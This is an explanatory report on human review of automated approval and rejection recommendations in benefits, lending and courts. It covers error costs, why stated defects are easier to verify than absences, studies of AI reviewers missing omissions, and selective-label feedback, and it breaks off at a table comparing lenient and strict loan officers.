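# Human review of automated approvals and rejections: which errors can be checked, and at what cost

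## What does a human reviewer of automated decisions have to check?

Benefits agencies, immigration authorities, insurers, banks and courts use software that recommends whether to grant or refuse a request, and they ask staff to review its recommendations. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reported that US states are adopting artificial intelligence to help run these programmes and lighten caseloads, and that advocates see little evidence of safeguards. Every regulatory regime relies on human oversight as its safeguard, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). How much protection this oversight provides depends on what the reviewer has to do, which differs between recommended refusals and recommended grants.

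A reviewer at a benefits office can check a rejection marked "income above the limit" by comparing the applicant's recorded income with the limit. To confirm an approval, the reviewer has to check every requirement of the scheme, because an approval is correct only if the applicant meets them all.

Even when a rejection states its ground, a reviewer has to check both whether the stated fact is true and whether it justifies rejection under the rule. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 (about $23) a month to people without income, and its system automatically checks applicants' bank accounts. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains that one test of income was whether the applicant had received any deposit. The deposit might have been a temporary loan, or money that the applicant was holding for someone else.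 In either case, a reviewer who confirmed only that the deposit existed would have upheld a wrong rejection.

### Two recommendations and two errors

An *approval recommendation* is the software's advice to grant a request, and a *rejection recommendation* is its advice to refuse one. A *false approval* is a request that the software recommends approving, or that the office approves, when it should have been rejected. A *false rejection* is a request that the software recommends rejecting, or that the office rejects, when it should have been approved.

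Both errors are defined by comparison with the right decision, which offices seldom know. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, remark that decision-makers who knew the right decision in each case would not need the software. Decision-makers can approximate the right decision by reviewing a sample of cases more intensively or by checking how earlier decisions turned out.

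"False approval" and "false rejection" are clearer terms than "false positive" and "false negative", because "positive" has no fixed meaning. Cofone and Strandburg call a decision positive when it benefits the person concerned, so for them an undeserved grant is a false positive. A fraud team that calls a suspicious transaction positive would use the same term for an honest customer's payment that it blocked.

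The *error cost ratio* is the loss from one false approval divided by the loss from one false rejection. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) uses the same ratio and examines how it affects a rule for approving industrial processes. As the ratio rises, the rule approves fewer processes, so fewer bad ones get through and more good ones are rejected, especially those close to the threshold. In criminal law, the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to be punished implies a ratio of one tenth, if acquittal counts as approval. Cofone and Strandburg also put the ratio below one for food stamps, arguing that society almost certainly loses more by denying them to a family that needs them than by providing them to a family that does not. They offer this as a judgement, without an estimate, and most offices have no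 firmer basis for their own ratio.

The *catch rate* is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers correct, out of those they see. If reviewers see 100 wrong rejections and overturn 30, the catch rate is 30%. If an office sends them only a random half of its files, that same catch rate corrects only about 15% of the office's errors. The catch rate also doesn't measure the harm done when a reviewer overturns a correct recommendation.

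The *review load* is the staff time that human review takes, measured in cases or minutes. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) sets two thresholds on the software's score and defines the load as the cases between them, which go to people, while the software decides the rest alone. It warns that cutting the load too aggressively can raise errors elsewhere. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) defines the load as the cases that people handle themselves plus the automated cases they audit, with any overlap counted once. Counting cases is enough when they all take equally long, but minutes are the better unit when approvals and rejections take different times.

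### Who decides, and when

Offices combine people and software in three main ways: the software advises and a person decides every case, the software decides some cases alone, or people only audit decisions afterwards. The common labels (a human "in", "on" or "over" the loop) are imprecise. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) instead classifies the person's role by whether there would be a decision if the person did nothing. If not, the person is a gate. If the decision would go through anyway and the person can only stop or change it, the person is a switch.

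**The software advises and a person decides every case.** Michigan uses this arrangement for food aid under the federal Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). Its MiCARA tool looks for possible errors before staff approve a case, and the state says the eligibility specialist remains responsible for every decision, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. The tool made 17,500 of these reviews within three months and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors. Officials have not disclosed how often it flags correct cases, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the specialists' work consists of clearing them.

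This arrangement gives the strongest control but is also the slowest, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that it degrades into rubber-stamping when reviewers have too many cases. Baum and Laux's definition counts a mandatory signature as a gate even when signing has become routine, so the existence of a gate is not evidence that anyone checks the decisions. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical failure of this safeguard involving Avola, a decision-support tool for benefits caseworkers. The caseworker has the final say but may feel compelled to accept an output that seems neutral and objective, and an eligible person then loses the benefit. This is an example of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to rely on the absence of a warning, without enough checking.

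**The software decides some cases alone.** For the Scottish Child Payment, Social Security Scotland's computer checks whether an application meets the award criteria. If it does, the computer makes the award; if not, the case goes to a case worker, according to mygov.scot's *Automated decision making*. Every refusal therefore involves a person, but the computer can make an award without human review.

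When a process is partly automated, the claim that "people review our decisions" may not be true of every decision. *Is That Your Final Decision?*, a legal analysis of the European Union's rules on automated decisions, points out that some people can still receive a wholly automated decision even when the process as a whole has adequate human input. An early automated stage can also rule out outcomes before a human reviewer opens the file.

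**People only audit afterwards.** Staff examine decisions that have already taken effect, individually or in aggregate, and use what they find to correct the system. Baum and Laux note that elapsed time does not distinguish this arrangement from others. Staff who check a batch overnight, before the office releases it in the morning, are not auditing in this sense, because they can still stop a wrong decision before it affects anyone. Auditing can handle large volumes, but it detects harm to individuals late.

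The law may treat reviewing each decision differently from only auditing a sample. In draft guidance that it updated in March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, asks for "meaningful" human involvement. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, the reviewer must have the authority and training to change the outcome, and must weigh the relevant data before the decision applies to the person. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unchecked. On this reading, an office that only audits is making solely automated decisions, even if its audits are good.

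### Ten thousand applications

In an invented example, a benefits office receives 10,000 applications, 8,000 from eligible applicants and 2,000 from ineligible ones. Eligibility depends on five requirements, and a reviewer needs 3 minutes to check each one, so a full check of one file takes 15 minutes. The office's software recommends rejecting 1,800 of the ineligible applicants and 400 of the eligible ones, and approving everyone else.

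| | Eligible | Not eligible | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval recommendation | 7,600 | 200 (false approvals) | 7,800 | 2.6% |
| Rejection recommendation | 400 (false rejections) | 1,800 | 2,200 | 18% |
| All recommendations | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 6% |

The software decides 94% of 10,000 files correctly, but its error rate is much higher for rejections than for approvals. About one rejection in every five or six is wrong, compared with one approval in 39. If each file takes 15 minutes to check and the reviewer recognises every error, finding a false rejection takes under an hour and a half on average, and finding a false approval takes nearly ten hours. Checking every file in full would take 2,500 hours. The reviewer would spend 1,950 of those hours on approvals and find 200 errors, then find another 400 in the 550 hours spent on rejections. The gap widens further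 if a reviewer can confirm a rejection from its stated ground alone.

A tool that approved 600 ineligible people and rejected no eligible ones would also score 94%, as would a tool that rejected 600 eligible people and approved no ineligible ones. Reviewers could ignore the first tool's rejections and the second tool's approvals. A tool that approved everyone would score 80%.

There is a further trap in the table. Counted by applicant, the software does worse with the ineligible: it gets 10% of them wrong (200 of 2,000) and only 5% of the eligible (400 of 8,000). Counted by recommendation, the rejections are by far the less reliable. Both counts are correct. Eligible applicants outnumber ineligible ones four to one, so a small error rate among them produces more mistakes than a larger rate among the rest. In general, if the software rejects a fraction *f* of the *E* eligible applicants and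 a fraction *d* of the *I* ineligible ones, then

share of rejections that are wrong = *fE* / (*fE* + *dI*).

With *f* = 0.05, *d* = 0.9, *E* = 8,000 and *I* = 2,000, this gives 400/2,200, or 18%. If half of the 10,000 applicants were ineligible instead, the same software, with the same *f* and *d*, would wrongly reject 250 people out of 4,750 rejections (5.3%) and wrongly approve 500 out of 5,250 approvals (9.5%). Approvals would then be more likely to be wrong than rejections, although the software hasn't changed. An office therefore has to estimate these shares on its own applicants rather than take them from a vendor's test or another programme.

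Real systems can do far worse on their adverse findings than the invented one. Blake recounts that Michigan's earlier MiDAS system, which looked for fraud in unemployment claims, wrongly accused about 40,000 people in its first two years, and that when the state reviewed 22,000 of the fraud determinations, 93% involved no fraud. A reviewer of those findings needed to know that error rate, however accurate MiDAS was across all claims. Averages can also hide differences between groups of applicants. In an example from Cofone and Strandburg, a system with an overall error rate of 10% is 97% accurate for one group and 65% accurate for another.

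### Who bears the loss

In the benefits office, the payer, and ultimately the public, funds the 200 false approvals, while the 400 applicants who are falsely rejected go without benefits. Whoever chooses or configures the software is usually on the payer's side, and Cofone and Strandburg list reasons why they might prefer wrong refusals to wrong grants. Overseers may notice wrong grants more readily, and a grant may oblige the organisation to provide a service that benefits other people. An office that expects many complaints about refusals has the opposite incentive. A lopsided pattern of errors can therefore reflect either a defensible policy or the office's convenience, and a reviewer cannot tell which from the pattern alone.

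SNAP shows how a published measure can give states more reason to prevent payment errors than wrongful denials. Its national payment error rate, 10.62% in the 2025 fiscal year, covers overpayments and underpayments but not eligible people who were wrongly denied, whom the programme counts separately. Under a recent federal law, most states with a rate of 6% or more will eventually have to pay 5, 10 or 15% of the cost of benefits. A finance commentator told Blake that a state could improve its rate while an eligible family goes without food aid. This is a prediction, and there is no evidence yet that states have acted on the incentive.

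In January 2025 South Africa's High Court struck down several of the grant's regulations, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. The government appealed. At the hearing in August 2026 the Treasury argued that widening the grant as the court had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, as Damons (2026) reported in *South Africa*. The judges reserved their decision. Campaigners on the other side put wrongful exclusion by the database checks at 33%, according to Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*. Both figures come from parties to the case, and one is in rand while the other is a share of people, so anyone setting an error cost ratio would have to put them in a common unit.

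Approving a request can also harm someone. When a company sues over a debt and the defendant never responds, the company can ask the court for a default judgment, which imposes the debt on the absent defendant without a contest. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 debt collection cases in which the Superior Court of Los Angeles had granted such requests. In 4% of them, the audit found major defects that should have prevented judgment entirely, such as a claim past its legal time limit. Another 10% called for a smaller sum, and 32% contained errors that the company should have had to amend first. Only the 4% are false approvals in the strict sense. In the other flawed cases, the right decision was neither to approve the request as filed nor to reject it. The audit covered only granted requests, so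 it doesn't show how many good claims the court turned away.

Human reviewers made these errors without software. The court's research attorneys have an average of four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen requirements in a file of about 55 pages. The law students who annotated the cases for the audit took 14.1 minutes per case. Defendants respond in only 6% of the court's debt collection cases, so there is rarely anyone to point out what a reviewer missed. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that recommends a finding on each requirement and leaves the decision to court staff. For those staff, "approve" is the recommendation that can ruin a household, whereas at the benefits office it is "reject".

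Wrong approvals and wrong rejections do different amounts of harm, and which does more depends on the setting and on whose loss counts. Approvals and rejections also differ in *checkability*, meaning how much work a reviewer needs to tell whether a recommendation is right and how reliably that work settles it. The first file takes one comparison of income with a limit, while the second involves five requirements. Another difference is whether anyone notices the mistake later. A refused applicant knows about the refusal and has a motive to appeal, although the South African campaigners say that 99% of appeals fail, so an error may stand even after the applicant notices it. Someone who receives money by mistake has little reason to report it. In lending, wrong approvals are easier to notice because they show up as missed payments, whereas the bank never learns whether an applicant it turned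 down would have repaid.

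## Why is a stated defect easier to check than the absence of any defect?

The benefits office in the invented example grants a claim only if the applicant meets all five requirements. A reviewer can therefore confirm that an applicant is ineligible by finding one failed requirement, but must check all five to confirm that the applicant is eligible.

A *witness* is a single fact that settles a claim once confirmed. If the scheme requires a valid identity document, an expired one is a witness for rejection, but no single fact is a witness for approval. A witness must be decisive as well as true. The South African bank deposits were not decisive, because they might have been loans.

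### Three minutes to agree, fifteen to overturn

When the software recommends rejecting a claim because the applicant's income is above the limit, the reviewer needs 3 minutes to compare the two figures. If the income is too high, the review is finished. If it isn't, the reviewer still can't grant the claim, because the applicant may fail one of the four other requirements. Checking those takes another 12 minutes.

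| Recommendation | What the reviewer finds | Requirements checked | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject, one ground stated | The ground holds | 1 | 3 |
| Reject, one ground stated | The applicant is eligible | 5 | 15 |
| Approve | The applicant is eligible | 5 | 15 |
| Approve | One requirement fails | 1 to 5 | 3 to 15 (9 on average) |

The average of 9 minutes assumes that the failed requirement is equally likely to come up at any point in the check. With *k* requirements that take *c* minutes each, confirming a sound rejection takes *c* minutes and confirming a sound approval takes *kc* minutes, so the gap grows with the number of requirements. For the research attorneys at the Los Angeles court, four minutes per case comes to less than 20 seconds per requirement.

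Across the office's 10,000 applications, the stated grounds save a lot of time. Reviewers can confirm the 1,800 correct rejections in 90 hours and overturn the 400 false ones in 100, so all the rejections take 190 hours instead of the 550 that full checks would need. The 7,800 approvals still take about 1,930 hours. Finding a false rejection now takes about half an hour on average, while the time for a false approval hardly changes. (The sums assume that every correct rejection states a true ground and that each wrongly approved applicant fails exactly one requirement.)

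The short check is also enough to expose a false rejection, because an eligible applicant meets all five requirements, including the one the software marked as failed. With a false approval, the reviewer isn't told which requirement to check.

These review times give a busy reviewer a reason to accept whatever the software recommends. Overturning a rejection takes five times as long as upholding it. The average rejection in the example takes just over 5 minutes, and an office that turned this average into a target of 5 minutes per file would give reviewers enough time to uphold any rejection but too little to overturn one. Properly confirming an approval takes longer than any other outcome, so the quickest option is to sign without checking.

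Checkability also depends on how reliable the check is, and checks against long lists of requirements are less reliable. Suppose a reviewer misreads 2% of the requirements that applicants meet and records them as failed. The risk of a false alarm is then 2% for one requirement and 9.6% for five (1 − 0.98⁵), if the misreadings are independent. With five requirements, this reviewer would wrongly reject about 730 of the 7,600 correct approvals while looking for 200 false approvals. Fully checking every approval would therefore cause more errors than it corrected, unless somebody took a second look at each defect the reviewer reported.

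### When the approval is the quicker one to check

Whether an approval or a rejection is easier to check depends on what must be true for it to be correct. One example is enough to confirm that at least one condition holds, but confirming that all of them hold, or that none does, requires checking each one. Suppose a fee waiver is open to anyone who receives any one of five listed benefits. A reviewer can confirm an approval that names the benefit in 3 minutes. A rejection is correct only if the applicant receives none of the five, so the reviewer has to check them all, which takes 15 minutes.

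Many schemes mix the two forms. Suppose a grant requires residence, an income below the limit, and any one of three circumstances: a disability, a dependent child or an age over 60. Confirming an approval takes 9 minutes, because the reviewer must check residence, income and one circumstance. Confirming a rejection for non-residence takes 3 minutes, but confirming that none of the three circumstances applies takes 9. To estimate its review load, an office therefore needs to know the grounds for its rejections as well as their number.

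Each exception makes a stated ground slower to check, because the reviewer has to rule it out. For example, if loans and money held for other people don't count as income, a reviewer checking "income above the limit" has to confirm that the money received still exceeds the limit after subtracting these amounts.

Some rejections that seem to state a defect actually claim an absence, such as "No proof of payment in the file." To confirm this claim, the reviewer has to read the whole file, whereas one receipt is enough to refute it. Finding nothing in the folder where receipts usually go confirms very little. Even a complete search shows only what is in the file, and the applicant may have paid and sent the receipt to another department. Asking the applicant is often the quicker way to get a reliable answer, because the applicant knows whether a receipt exists and can point to it.

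Lawyers who check AI-drafted documents have the same difficulty. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) contrasts a fabricated citation, which a lawyer can look up in a legal database, with a binding precedent that the draft omits. Nothing in the draft points to the missing precedent, so the lawyer has to redo the research to find it.

Approvals can also contain claims of absence. If one of the five requirements is "no undeclared income", the reviewer can search the databases the office has access to, but there is no complete list of places where income might be. How long to search is the office's choice, and after 15 minutes the answer may still be wrong.

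### Why a reviewer cannot rule out omissions

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes precise the difference between what is slow to check and what is impossible to settle. In its argument, a reviewer receives a list of supposedly acceptable answers and may ask a perfect oracle whether any given candidate belongs on it. The reviewer can find wrong entries by asking about each one on the list, but has to think of a missing entry before asking about it.

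Suppose two possible versions of the truth agree on every candidate the reviewer has named but differ on one that the reviewer hasn't. The oracle gives the same answers in both, so the reviewer cannot tell which version is true and cannot certify that the list is complete. This argument applies when the reviewer has too few questions to go through every unlisted candidate and no outside information about how many entries there should be or what they should cover. Chen and colleagues conclude that a reviewer may well notice an omission but cannot prove that there are none.

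A benefits office usually knows what to check for most of its decisions, because the scheme's rules list the requirements. A reviewer can therefore confirm an approval with five requirements by checking each one, though this is slow. It is still just as hard to confirm an absence when the rules require that something not exist anywhere, such as undeclared income.

Chen and colleagues also measured the difference. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1, now an older model, lists that were supposed to contain every word, out of 15, that satisfied a simple rule, such as containing a double letter. The model could see all 15 words, so it had the information it needed. Some lists were correct, some had two wrong words added, and some had two right words missing. The model had to name any words to remove or add. A second version of the test used synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database.

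| Planted error | Model named it | Model made the same kind of edit to a correct list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong word added (rule) | 94% | 64% | +30 points |
| Right word missing (rule) | 64% | 54% | +9 points |
| Wrong word added (synonyms) | 86% | 65% | +20 points |
| Right word missing (synonyms) | 57% | 84% | −27 points |

The model "corrected" more than half of the lists that needed no correction, so many of its hits in the first column may owe more to its tendency to edit than to an ability to find errors. After subtracting these false alarms, Chen and colleagues found that the model clearly detected wrong entries in both versions. For missing words under the simple rules, the 95% interval runs from −1 to +20 points, which is compatible with no detection. The negative figure for synonyms is harder to interpret because WordNet lacks some synonyms, so a few of the "false"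 additions may have been right.

On the synonym lists, smaller models had a wider raw gap between finding wrong entries and finding missing ones. Two of them named 71% and 86% of the wrong entries but only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. A larger model found 38% of the missing words but proposed more than five unsupported additions for each list that was already complete.

These rates probably understate what current models can do, because Chen and colleagues ran most of their tests without step-by-step reasoning. When GPT-5.1 had to write out such a rule-based list itself, turning reasoning on raised its score from 0.67 to 0.98, where 1 means a complete list with no wrong entries. A model that goes through 15 words one at a time answers 15 closed questions instead of one open question. The argument about certainty doesn't depend on the model, and it still holds wherever nobody can supply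 the 15 words.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took notes of medical consultations and either removed a fact or added or altered one. AI reviewers then compared the notes with the transcripts. Eight versions of the reviewer scored the flawed note below its correct counterpart in 79 to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, and in 50 to 63% when it was an omission. Ties counted as half, so 50% is chance.

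The researchers then had the reviewer list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note, instead of asking whether anything was missing. On single notes, the more sensitive of two such methods still flagged only 37% of the notes with an omission, along with 6% of the complete ones. But the best of the original designs with a comparable false-alarm rate had flagged 8% of the notes with an omission.

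### Judging a whole proof and judging a named error

Like the office's approvals, a mathematical proof is valid only if every necessary step holds, so one serious error invalidates it. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, used this to split the reviewer's job in two. In their system, OSVerify, one component searches a solution for possible errors, and another decides whether each proposed error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution.

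The comparison of the two tasks used 94 solutions to research-level problems, 59 invalid and 35 valid. In the whole-solution task, the AI model gpt-oss-120b judged each solution 15 times, and the solution's score was the share of votes to reject it. In the named-error task, the same model was given the problem, the solution and one proposed error, and voted 15 times on whether that error was substantial.

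The result for each task is an *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen faulty item gets a higher fault score than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counted as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For whole solutions the AUROC was 0.68. The 59 invalid and 35 valid solutions form 2,065 possible pairs, and the model in effect put about 1,400 of them in the right order. For named errors the AUROC was 0.90. AUROC measures only the ranking, not where to draw the line between passing and rejecting, so 0.90 doesn't mean that 90% of the verdicts were right.

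Some of the gap between 0.68 and 0.90 could come from differences in the items and who labelled them. The 0.68 is for ranking solutions that people had labelled valid or invalid, while the 0.90 is for ranking proposed errors that a different AI model had labelled.

Better evidence comes from running both methods on the same solutions. Nie and colleagues allowed each method to reject at most 5% of the valid solutions. Repeated voting on whole solutions then rejected 36% of the invalid ones, and OSVerify rejected 58%. On problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, voting rejected 38% and OSVerify 70%. These results overstate how well both methods work, because the researchers set the cut-off on the solutions they were testing. In a separate check, they set the cut-off beforehand using other Putnam solutions. OSVerify rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions and 2 of 50 valid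 ones, while voting rejected no solutions of either kind. Searching for errors takes computing time, but OSVerify also did at least as well as voting when both had the same computing budget.

The search for errors remains the weak part. A pass covers only the errors that the system proposed. On one set of problems, a better judge of errors made almost no difference because the search had not found the errors in the remaining bad solutions. Nie and colleagues describe a draft proof of a number theory conjecture with a mistake that human readers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed. Those clean reviews had not shown that the draft was sound, but once OSVerify identified the mistake, there was a specific claim to check.

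A named error can also be real without invalidating the conclusion. OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI mathematics preprints it examined, and human experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions stood after revision. Similarly, a misspelt name on a benefits form is a real defect but rarely a reason for refusal, so a reviewer has to check both whether the defect exists and whether it justifies refusal.

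### From models and proofs to caseworkers

Chen and colleagues state their argument for both human and machine reviewers. After confirming four of five requirements, a person has no more information about the fifth than a machine would. The experiments show that the difference between checking a stated defect and checking that there is no defect can be large in practice, even when the reviewer has all the information and no deadline.

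The sizes of the gaps may not apply to people. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other planted errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. Though small, the study suggests that people may miss both kinds of error at similar rates, whereas the models mostly missed omissions.

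Unlike the models, caseworkers can telephone an applicant, and experienced ones know which documents tend to go missing. But they also have queues to clear and targets to meet. They receive the stated ground as part of a recommended decision, whereas OSVerify presents a proposed error as a claim to test, with "not real" as one of the standard answers. Automation bias could lead caseworkers to accept a stated ground because it is specific. The studies suggest that a stated ground takes less work to check, but they don't show that caseworkers will check it.

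Facts in a benefits file can also be less clear than steps in a proof. Two payslips may show different incomes for the same month, and then even the 3-minute check requires the reviewer to judge which one to believe.

### Risk scores and judgements of merit

Some recommendations can't be proved right or wrong by any single piece of evidence. Suppose a lender's software rejects an applicant because the estimated chance of default is 30% and the limit is 25%. A reviewer can confirm within seconds that the estimate exceeds the limit, but this shows only that the software applied the threshold. Nothing in the file shows whether the estimate is right. Even the outcome wouldn't show this, since an applicant with a true 30% risk of default has a 70% chance of repaying. Testing the estimate takes many cases. If it is right, about 300 of every 1,000 borrowers with that score should default.

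The reviewer can still check the inputs to the score. If an income was typed with a missing zero, the software should score the application again, though the error doesn't show that the applicant deserves the loan. If the inputs are all correct, the reviewer still doesn't know whether the rejection was right. The same is true of an approval with an estimated risk of 20%.

Judgements of merit, such as whether a research proposal is original enough to fund, raise a different problem, because competent reviewers may disagree even about a narrow question. In *OmitEHR* (2026), a study of software that looks for omissions in AI-written hospital summaries, two clinicians judged 250 specific candidates, so neither had to search for omissions. They agreed that 71 were meaningful omissions but disagreed about another 70, more than a quarter of all the candidates.

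Written criteria can narrow such disagreements. When Fox and colleagues had pairs of AI models grade how serious various omissions were, agreement rose from 0.18 without a written guide to 0.66 with one, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although the models and the items also differed between the two runs. Two graders can still agree and be wrong if they follow a poor guide. But criteria can turn part of a judgement into questions of fact. If a fund requires three years of research experience and rejects an applicant for having only two, a reviewer can check the applicant's record. If the stated reason is "not original enough", a reviewer who disagrees can offer a different opinion, but no single fact would show that the recommendation was a mistake.

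## Which mistakes come to light after the decision?

Mistakes come to light through outcomes, such as missed loan payments, which mostly reveal false approvals, and through appeals, which mostly reveal false rejections. The two push an institution in opposite directions. A lender that learns only from defaults sees reasons to refuse more people but never to refuse fewer. If an insurer learns only from appeals, all its evidence favors approving more, because patients don't appeal approvals.

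Appeals depend on who loses by the decision. In the Los Angeles debt cases, that is the absent defendant, who would be appealing a wrong approval.

### Why refused applicants leave no outcome

In machine learning, the true outcome of a case is its *label*. *Selective labels* are labels that the decision-maker sees only for cases decided one way, usually approvals. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) coined the term and illustrated it with bail. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compared judges with an algorithm that predicts crime and had the same problem, because no one could observe what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The outcomes of released defendants don't show this, because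 judges release the people who look safer.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes consulting for a microlending company that wanted to test software on its old files. When an officer had granted a loan that the software would have refused, the company could check the repayment record to see which decision was right. It had no such record when an officer had refused a loan that the software would have granted, because the loan was never made. The company could therefore measure the losses that the software would have prevented, but not how many good customers the company would have gained by using it.

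*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) distinguishes between labels that are missing because the truth is hidden and labels that are missing because the outcome never happened. A full check of the file can usually show whether a refused benefits applicant was eligible on the day of the application. But a refused borrower never had the chance to repay, so checking the file can't show whether they would have.

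Suppose the benefits office in the invented example follows up only its approvals. A year later it compares all 7,800 with tax records and finds the 200 false approvals. That means 7,600 of the software's 10,000 recommendations were right and 200 were wrong, but the office doesn't know how many of the 2,200 rejections were right. The software's accuracy could be anywhere from 76%, if every rejection was wrong, to 98%, if every rejection was right. The true figure is 94%, but the office can't determine that from its records. The range is 22 points wide because the software rejected 22% of applicants, so the more applicants a tool rejects, the less an office can learn about its accuracy from approvals alone.

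An office that overlooked the gap would report 97.4% accuracy, the figure for the cases it had followed up. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that such figures may overstate accuracy where it matters most. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, and Liu and colleagues point out that an assessment based only on observed outcomes may misjudge whether a system meets this requirement.

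A fairness check can fail completely if it covers only the people a system accepted. One common measure compares the share of qualified people accepted in each group. Valdrighi and colleagues show that, among accepted people, this share is always 100%, so the check finds no difference between groups regardless of how the system treats the people it rejects.

### Apple tasting

*Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) models this one-sided feedback mathematically. A learner accepts or rejects a series of items, such as apples, and finds out whether an item was good only if it accepts the item. Accepting a bad apple and rejecting a good one both count as mistakes, but the learner never finds out about the second kind.

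A small example shows how a lack of feedback on rejections leads to more mistakes. A buyer is offered 10,000 apples, 100 from each of 100 trees. At most one tree bears good apples, and the buyer doesn't know which one, if any. If the buyer learned whether each apple was good, even after rejecting it, they could reject everything until a good apple turned up and make at most one mistake. If they can find out only by tasting, they have to taste an apple from every tree, which can mean 100 bad apples, or skip some trees and risk missing 100 good ones. Tasting from a random half of the trees means 50 bad apples if no tree is good, or an average of 50 missed good apples if one is.

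*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that gets feedback only on the items it accepts, in the case where some rule available to it is perfectly accurate. The paper proves that the expected number of mistakes over *T* items stays constant, grows like √*T* or grows in proportion to *T*, depending on how varied the possible rules are. The √*T* pattern never arises when the learner gets feedback on every item, so it results from learning only from accepted items. √*T* is a small share of a large number of items (1% of 10,000, 0.1% of a million), but to keep mistakes that low, the learner has to deliberately accept some items that look bad.

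*Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) says the most common approach is to accept people whose predicted result passes a threshold and then update the model only on the people accepted. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example of how this goes wrong. The model accepts only one type of applicant, and every accepted applicant succeeds. Each time the decision-maker refits the model to these successes, the best fit is the most extreme setting available, and no failures appear in the data to correct it.

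Two later papers extend the model in ways that matter for offices. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) shows that when a perfect rule exists, a learner that never uses chance can learn whatever a randomised learner can. An institution could therefore choose its exploratory approvals by a fixed procedure instead of a lottery. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) lets the learner choose which item to judge next, as a company does when it picks applicants to interview. This adds a fourth pattern, in which the number of mistakes keeps growing, but no faster than the logarithm of the number of items. Choosing the order doesn't help the buyer with the 100 trees, who still has to visit each one.

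The model leaves out two difficulties with judging loans. Tasting an apple shows immediately whether it is good, but a borrower can take years to default. Even then, a single default doesn't prove that approving the loan was a mistake.

### Approving some doubtful cases at random

A lender can check its rejections by approving some applicants it would normally refuse, chosen at random. Suppose it normally refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 25%, and each year 1,000 applicants have estimated risks between 25% and 35%, with an average of 30%. The lender grants loans to 100 of them at random. If the estimates are right, about 30 will default. If only 10 do, the software has been overestimating the risk. Each of the 100 borrowers represents ten applicants, so the lender can infer that about 900 of the 1,000 would have repaid. These loans provide no data on applicants with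 estimated risks above 35%.

The inference holds only if the lender picks the borrowers entirely at random. If a loan officer drops applicants who seem untrustworthy, the sample is no longer random. The lender also has to treat trial borrowers like any others, because extra reminders or a lower interest rate would change how many repay.

For the benefits office, the truth about a rejection is hidden but not missing, so the office can run the lottery without paying anyone by mistake. It picks 110 of the 2,200 rejections at random and checks each file in full, which takes 27.5 hours. About 20 of the applicants will turn out to be eligible. From a sample of this size, the office can estimate that between 11% and 25% of its rejections are wrong, with the usual 95% confidence, which means roughly 240 to 560 people. The possible range for the software's accuracy shrinks from 76–98% to about 92–96%.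 (Auditors can sample closed cases in the same way.)

Random approval is harder to defend where one mistake can do great harm. A judge who thinks a defendant is dangerous can't release that person just to improve the court's data. But a decision-maker that never tries approving people it would normally reject may keep repeating its errors. Valdrighi and colleagues cite 2020 work by Kilbertus and others showing that policies have to explore through random decisions to avoid making bias worse.

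Inconsistent staff accidentally produce some evidence of wrongful rejections. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, argues that when people screen résumés erratically, they let through some candidates they would usually reject, and employers can then see how those candidates do. Software trained on the records can remove the screeners' biases if their decisions were inconsistent enough; otherwise it will codify the biases or make them worse. An office that trains its staff to decide uniformly may therefore treat applicants more equally but lose evidence that could show its shared standard is wrong.

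### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

An institution that won't approve cases at random may still assign them at random to people who differ in strictness. For example, a lender might randomly assign 1,000 applications to each of two loan officers.

| | Lenient officer | Strict officer |
|---|---|---|
| Granted and repaid | 810 | 651 |
| Granted and defaulted | 90 | 49 |
| Refused | 100 | 300 |

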